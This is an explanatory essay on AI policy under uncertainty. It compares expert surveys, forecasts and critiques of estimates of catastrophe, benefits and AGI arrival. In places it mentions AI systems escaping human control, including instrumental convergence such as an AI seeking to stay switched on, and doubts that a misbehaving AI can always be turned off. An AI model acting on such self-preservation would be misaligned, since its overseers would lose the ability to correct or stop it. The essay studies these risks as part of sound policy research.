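# Setting policy when advanced AI might be catastrophic, transformative or neither

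## What has to be decided, and what is uncertain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a computer program. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want to build what is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can compete with people at almost every mental task. Some people who know the field well think such systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Many of them also think they could cure diseases and make the world far richer. Others expect neither, or at least nothing so sudden.

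Governments and funders have to set policy while that argument goes on. They face two-sided uncertainty, meaning that very good and very bad outcomes are both too likely to ignore. People are unsure of three separate things: whether and when a very powerful AI will arrive, whether it will cause a catastrophe, and how large its benefits will be.

### Arrival, catastrophe and benefits

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, sets out the case for expecting it. Farming and the steam engine each let people produce more, which supported more people with more ideas, but the pace of change always depended on how fast people could think and work. Machines that do the thinking, including designing better machines, would remove that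 limit. A change on the scale of industrialisation might then take decades or less.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. A good one gives a spread of probabilities rather than a single date, as a builder does when he gives even odds of finishing your kitchen by June and a 90% chance of finishing by September.

It matters a lot whether a forecast is about AI's abilities or its effects on society, because two people can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree by decades about when it will change people's lives. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats a broad range of timelines as plausible, including some in which AI matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks before the end of this decade. But society may take a long time to feel the effects. Arvind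 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make this point with the history of electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos hardly showed in productivity figures, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around them.

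A catastrophe, in the strict sense, is human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control. A person's credence in a claim like "AI will cause a catastrophe" is the probability they assign to it, given what they know. If you are 90% sure that you locked the front door this morning, the 90% describes your knowledge, since the door is either locked or it isn't. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), Alex Turner, a safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, put his credence in an AI catastrophe at about one in three and called it an intuitive judgement rather than the output of a formal model.

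Turner's figure covered both extinction and a "catastrophic derailment" of civilisation, and small differences in wording like this can change an estimate a lot. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Quoting only one of them can mislead readers about how worried Christiano is.

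*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lays down what an estimate has to state before anyone can use it: the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the span of time, and the evidence and assumptions. The paper uses "catastrophe" for a civilisation-scale disaster from which people might recover, and keeps "existential" for the permanent loss. With C for the disaster and E for the permanent loss,

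P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sudden AI disaster has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a one-in-five chance of being permanent. The chance of a permanent disaster is then 2%. Humanity might also lose control gradually, as institutions change, without any disaster. If that has a 3% chance, the total chance of permanent harm is 5%. Anyone who considers only sudden disasters leaves out the 3%.

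The size of the benefits gets less attention than the other two unknowns, even though every argument for going faster depends on it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most prominent people alarmed about AI, accepts that humanity could gain immensely in health, the environment and prosperity if someone finds a way to control such systems and political institutions stop people from abusing them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even safe AI brings benefits automatically, since firms and governments have to reorganise to get them. They also see no reliable way to measure the benefits lost to a restriction.

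### How the three are linked

The benefits and dangers of advanced AI are hard to estimate separately, because the same capability produces both. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about automated research, which could bring medical breakthroughs but also produce new weapons faster than anyone can build protection against them. So a person who becomes more confident that powerful AI is coming should usually raise their estimates of both the benefits and the danger.

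If advanced AI arrives early, its benefits come sooner, but there is less time to prepare. Bengio observes that legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place, while nobody knows when they must be ready.

Catastrophe does not strictly require transformative AI. An AI that is good only at biology could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, even if AI had otherwise barely changed the world. Still, most estimates concern the transformative case, and many are conditional on it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated how likely an extremely bad outcome would be if someone built AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. The overall risk is that estimate multiplied by the chance that such AI gets built. Someone who sees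 a 50% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe after arrival therefore puts the overall risk at 5%, as does someone who is certain of arrival but sees a 5% chance of catastrophe. Evidence of slowing progress should reassure the first person, but the second would need evidence that engineers can control such systems.

A third possibility is that AI stays an ordinary technology, though its effects could still be large. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describes transformative effects that unfold over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the change will be slow enough for institutions to adapt and that people will stay in control throughout. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title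 in an ideal world, and insist that they never meant to downplay the adjustment.

This third possibility is what makes the choice awkward:

| How AI would turn out without special precautions | Heavy precaution, such as a halt or strict licensing | Light precaution |
|---|---|---|
| It causes a catastrophe | May prevent it | The catastrophe happens |
| It transforms life for the better | Delays the benefits | The benefits come early |
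| It stays an ordinary technology | Costs money and freedom, and prevents no catastrophe | Ordinary regulation deals with ordinary harms |

In the bottom row, heavy precaution is wasted, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it also does harm. If rules leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, many products come to depend on the same model, and one flaw in it affects them all. Defenders also lose tools they could have used to find weaknesses before attackers do. *An Anthology of Global Risk* uses "response risk" as a general term for the danger that advice about existential threats does net harm. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their own preference for encouraging freely available models, which would make society more resilient if AI is ordinary, could let a dangerous system loose if it isn't.

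Some people who expect the ordinary outcome still think AI could do great harm. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of environmental apocalypticism, gives little credence to the idea that AI will have motives of its own. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and that the sensible remedies tend to be less sweeping than either side supposes.

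### The decisions, and who makes them

An estimate is worth refining only if a different answer would change what somebody does. As a reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter pointed out, if we would make the same choices at any probability of catastrophe between 10% and 90%, we don't need a more precise figure within that range. It therefore helps to know the four main choices.

Legislatures decide how much public money to spend on reducing the risk, and agencies divide it up. Private funders make their own grants, and AI companies decide how much of their staff and computing power goes to safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than on climate change. Whether that is too few depends on what their work achieves, which is usually judged by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied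 by its probability. For example, if you have a one in ten chance of ruining a $600 phone this year, your expected loss is $60, so full insurance at $40 is a good buy.

Calculating how much public money to spend on safety requires a monetary value for saving lives. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is based on small reductions in many people's risk of death, not on the worth of a particular person. In the United States it is about $10 million. If a crash barrier cuts the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers, it saves one life on average, so it is worth up to $10 million, or $100 a driver.

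For now, companies mostly decide how fast AI development goes, since each chooses when to train and release its next model. Legislatures could take over part of that decision by requiring licences, and governments could do so together by treaty. Turner wants to slow the largest training runs and let smaller firms carry on. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, goes further and calls for a pause now. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But if one company slowed down alone, its rivals would pass it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*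 calls this a collective action problem and proposes an agreement between states to solve it.

Legislatures have to decide which measures to require, and agencies have to write the detailed rules and enforce them. Companies also make voluntary commitments, but they can change their minds. Possible measures include outside auditors, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, export controls on hardware, and bans on publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone can copy once they are public). Bengio thinks it is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy that elected governments, rather than company chiefs, should decide where to draw the line on publication.

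Some useful measures, such as better defences against pandemics or hacking, have little to do with AI companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the neglect of these measures to slow-moving government and to politicians finding it easier to justify acting on AI companies than on society at large.

Everyone who makes AI policy or funds AI research implicitly decides which arrival dates for advanced AI to prepare for. A legislature does so when it chooses the year a law takes effect, and a funder does so when it pays for a ten-year research programme instead of a quick fix. Google DeepMind's plan includes both slow research and "anytime" protections, which a developer can put in place whenever it needs them.

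### Why the risk is not like an asteroid

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements of it. Later observations resolved the uncertainty. Many people interpret "a 10% chance that AI destroys us" in the same way, as an estimate of an outcome that is already determined.

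The risk of an AI catastrophe isn't settled, because the outcome depends on what people do. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that astronomers can ignore human activity when they estimate the chance of an asteroid impact, but a government choosing a measure needs to know what the measure would change. Strictly speaking, even the asteroid estimate assumes that nobody deflects the asteroid, but human action affects every part of an estimate for AI.

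Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if companies race and 5% if governments impose strong controls. The first thinks there is a 30% chance of strong controls, so her overall estimate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%. The second puts that chance at 90%, which gives an overall estimate of 8.5%. They disagree only about what governments will do, even though the first sounds much more alarmed about AI. A government deciding whether to impose the controls needs the difference between 40% and 5%, and neither overall estimate is much use to it.

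People in the field call the overall probability of AI catastrophe "p(doom)", and many of them dislike the figure because the risk depends on what people do. A commenter on Isaac's *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that it breeds fatalism, as if it were a constant of physics. In the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, another commenter said that the numbers worth discussing are mostly those that assume a particular strategy for reducing the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise says that such estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions, including those about institutional responses. Irving puts his own figure at about 50%, without claiming precision, and says that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

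The asteroid comparison may be apt in another respect. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (disaster caused by an AI that acts against its makers' intentions) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in the same sense. One can accept this and still think that the size of the misalignment risk, if it is real, depends on what we do.

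### The claim in dispute

Much of the public argument rests on the claim that a "non-zero and possibly significant" probability of catastrophe is enough to make the matter urgent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, described researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity in the next decade. Bengio argues that with stakes this high, even a low-probability event should rationally demand attention.

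*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing technology within a decade that "we can't be confident humanity would survive" is enough to warrant urgent investigation and precautionary measures. The 1% is the chance of building such technology, and the chance of dying from it would be lower. A reader who replied to *The basic argument for AI safety* would not accept even that 1%, because they think superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade.

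"Non-zero" adds almost nothing to the claim, since nearly everything has a non-zero chance of happening. The claim depends on "possibly significant", and on how large a probability has to be before it counts. "Urgent" is just as vague. It can mean funding more research this year, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want, or halting the most advanced work everywhere, which they think would do harm. A probability that easily justifies the research might be far too low to justify the halt.

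## How far apart are the experts' estimates?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses these two estimates to show how little prominent researchers agree. Most of their colleagues' estimates fall between the two, and researchers have tried to measure them in several surveys.

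### Catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known of these surveys. Its *FAQ* lists four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts began the fourth in December 2024 by emailing 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results came out only in September 2026, so the answers are older than nearly all the AI systems now in use.

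The main question put to the researchers was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. According to figures reproduced in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the political commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

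The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in little more than a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when opinion as a whole has hardly moved.

Between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

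The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2022, produced much lower figures. Its participants were specialists in AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

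Some people who work at the leading companies are far more worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of filmed interviews, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These estimates are not necessarily typical of company staff. Palisade Research, the non-profit that filmed Nanda, says it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

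Estimates vary just as widely within the small Nordic part of the field. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts there about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought too little is known to give a number.

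### Very good outcomes

Researchers have collected fewer and vaguer estimates of the benefits. The most useful come from the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

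Most of the researchers (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who leaned towards optimism, 48.4% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who leaned towards pessimism, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So individual researchers often have the same two-sided uncertainty that governments face.

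In a smaller, more recent poll, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very good or fairly good, 19.4% expected it to be somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so the chance of an extremely negative effect could be much higher or lower than 9.7%.

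The public expects less benefit from AI than experts do. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

FRI has also asked how large AI's effects will be. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has questioned the same group of experts repeatedly since 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on the panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast covers only the size of AI's effects, which might include a great deal of harm. A technology of the century also seems to fall short of transformative AI, which has to match the Industrial Revolution. To weigh benefits against risks, a government would need something more like the probability that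 AI doubles incomes or halves cancer deaths by a given year, and none of these surveys includes it.

### Arrival dates

FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among its panel's experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

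These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which had about an 80% chance in the median forecast. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. For example, if someone gives an 80% chance of arrival this century and thinks that, in that case, AGI is as likely to come before 2050 as after, their chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so it doesn't reach 50% until after 2050.

Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a track record. In late July 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered, the community's date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. Its date for the "first general AI system", which has to pass harder tests, including assembling a model car, was October 2032. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, has a median estimate of 2038 for transformative AI.

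The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its dates every few months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists its November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI systems build better AI systems. It could start before AI is better than people at everything, so 2027 and FRI's 2050 conflict less than they seem to, though they are still very far apart.

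AI Impacts' fourth survey puts an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, at 2042. The first two surveys put it around 2060, and the 2023 survey put it at 2047. But AI Impacts also asked other researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their date was 2098. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task in 2042 would need another 56 years to do every job.

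The same gap appeared in 2023, when the two dates were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some may also have pictured companies replacing their workers, although the question was only about whether replacing them would be feasible.

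Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents in 2023 named the years by which they thought machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The answers imply a 50% chance within 17 years for the first group and within 34 years for the second. AI Impacts averages the two, since nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning such answers into one curve takes further judgement calls about how to fit a distribution to each person's answers and how to combine those distributions.

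The Cybernews researchers expected AGI much sooner than AI Impacts' respondents or FRI's panel did. About 22% thought it already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. Their definition only requires AGI to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is easier than beating nearly all professionals at everything.

### Why the groups differ

Estimates depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll in which the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event began, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The new wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event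 about human extinction are probably also more worried about it than most.

A milder form of this could affect the surveys of researchers, since around nine in ten of those invited never reply. In the fourth survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. If only 30% of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30%, or about 32%. To limit this bias, Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely in their 2023 invitations and offered $50 for taking part, which raised the response rate. They also looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

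The fourth survey may also miss the people closest to the newest systems. AI Impacts thinks it under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. That could make the survey's dates too late. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers see new systems before they are released, but they also work at, and often own shares in, firms whose value depends on rapid progress, so it isn't obvious which group is more likely to be right.

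Superforecasters differ from both. They usually begin with how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. They are also used to very small probabilities, whereas someone filling in a survey may never consider answering 0.1%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some other rare events. AI specialists' estimates would probably not shift so much, but part of the gap between 3% and 0.38% may come from how each group handles small probabilities.

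Discussion does not seem to close the gap between experts' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its tournament so that participants would try to persuade each other. They argued in teams over several months, but few changed their minds.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again with 22 people. Eleven were worried experts whose median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The other eleven, mostly superforecasters, had a median of 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

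Yet the two groups were close on another question. The worried experts gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covers a much longer period and a wider range of harm, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes to the agreement. Still, someone who gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe this century may consider AI dangerous.

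### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field's simpler explanation is that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics. He asked how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

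Participants who knew AI safety ideas tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

That goes further than his evidence allows. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated is 0.23, which corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. About ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded his study. They know the vocabulary and are much more worried than everyone else, so they alone could account for much of the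 correlation.

It is also unclear whether learning about safety research makes people more worried about AI or worried people are more likely to learn about it. People who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't a reason for others to study it. Climatologists know the most about climate science and are also the most convinced that people are warming the planet. Familiarity with safety research would correlate with higher risk estimates whether the field resembles astrology or climatology. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also found higher estimates among those who had thought more about AI risk, but a larger sample can't settle either question.

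Field's study also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages. One was a summary of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people want) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another was a news article that doesn't mention extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but most of the superforecasters also stayed sceptical after months of exposure to the arguments.

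A sceptic could even reverse Field's explanation and attribute worry to unfamiliarity with practical machine learning, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about it. Unfamiliarity probably explains only a small part of the disagreement, but it is still reasonable to want AI researchers to know the main safety arguments before dismissing them.

### Figures that look comparable but aren't

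The 2023 survey shows how much the wording can matter even when all the respondents come from the same pool:

| What Grace and colleagues asked about in 2023 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same with no deadline, but only through people's inability to control AI | 19.4% | 10% |
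| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 9% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet it got the highest figures, perhaps because naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine. The lowest mean came from the question that assumed very powerful machines exist. That assumption should raise the estimate, since it removes the chance that nobody ever builds them, but respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, which probably left less for the worst one.

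Setting a deadline hardly changed the answers, but in principle it can make a large difference. Irving's 50% from the previous section had no time limit in the interview that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites. Williams's 70% covers three years and assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so the two figures don't show which expert is more worried.

The estimates also cover disasters of different sizes. In the Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then. FRI used the same one-tenth threshold when it questioned experts and forecasters in spring 2026, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr.

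*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" outcomes. Losses of $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause, are enough to qualify. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing such outcomes by 2030. With pragmatic precautions in place, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

Sometimes a percentage is a forecast of experts' later judgments rather than the probability of an event. The average expert on FRI's panel gave 23% to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, which readers took to mean a 23% chance of it happening. According to a correction discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, the experts were predicting what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to what had happened. An expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and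 still answer 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to judge it rapid.

A repeated number is not always new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, answered AI Impacts' question. Their median answer matches the researchers' latest median. But language models learn from what people write, including articles about these surveys, so the match is weak evidence about the risk.

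Finally, asking people for a probability is different from asking what worries them most. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes.

AI Impacts asked the same question about risk in its two surveys, so those estimates in the table below can be compared directly, unlike most of the other figures.

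| Who, and when they answered | Risk | Benefit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' fourth survey, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3%, for extinction or similar, at any time | 34% would be most optimistic about humanity if AI progressed faster | 2042 for all tasks, 2098 for all occupations |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, same question | 68.3% think good outcomes likelier than bad | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations |
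| FRI, 2022 to 2026 | 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) for extinction by 2100, from 2022 | "Technology of the century" by 2040, from 2025 | AGI by 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) if it comes before 2100, from 2026 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | 9.7% of researchers expect an extremely negative effect | 48.5% expect a good effect | 66% think AGI exists or is at most five years away |
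| Metaculus, July 2026 | – | – | August 2028 for weakly general AI, October 2032 for the first general system |
| Ord | – | – | 2038 for transformative AI |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | – | – | 2027 for an intelligence explosion |

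## Can estimates this uncertain guide policy?

A legislature can find an expert to support almost any probability of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use any of these estimates. They think governments shouldn't impose burdens on people because of a forecast that nobody can justify. They don't object to forecasting as academic work, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision-makers.

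### No reference class and no theory

You can support a probability estimate by counting similar events. A car insurer estimates your risk from the accidents of a reference class of drivers, perhaps those in your city. Choosing the class takes judgement, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, the reference classes people have tried include the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we are unsure about.

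A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control it.

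A probability given without a reference class or a theory is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a risk at least a hundred times higher than a superforecaster at the 25th. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

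Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion about forecasts that AI will transform society. They think people disagree about these forecasts mainly because they have different views of how technology changes over time, and much less because some know more about computers. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of argument on people who consider a transformation inevitable. But a sceptic who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did also relies on a view of history.

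### Can a track record help?

We often trust people who have usually been right, even if they can't explain their judgement. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record in forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. They also use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't show whether someone overestimates rare events.

Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even when the chance is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared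 gap between the forecast and what happened, each would have to make about a trillion.

The numbers are so large because F and G use the same method 99% of the time, and the rest of the time G is less than one percentage point too high. If ε is G's minimum, here 0.01, F's average lead per forecast is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish a lead from luck grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it is roughly 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

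However, F and G forecast different events in this example, so F might get luckier questions. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Looking only at the long shots would be quicker still. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that each really have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were right, the probability that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none happened, that would be fairly good evidence that this person's figures are too high.

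Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates undetectable. But we would learn little about AI forecasts from the test unless the 300 events resembled an AI catastrophe, and the main difficulty is still that nobody has a reference class of such events.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are biased upward. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among safety researchers, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom prioritize AI risk. People already worried about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting.

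Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad mark, which no later success can offset. From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report one near the top.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best score on average by reporting the mean, about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that what we intuitively mean by her true belief may be closer to the median, 0.1%. But a government comparing a policy's cost with the expected harm needs the mean, and 3.4% doesn't exaggerate the risk, because a one-in-three chance of a 10% risk is already a risk of more than 3%.

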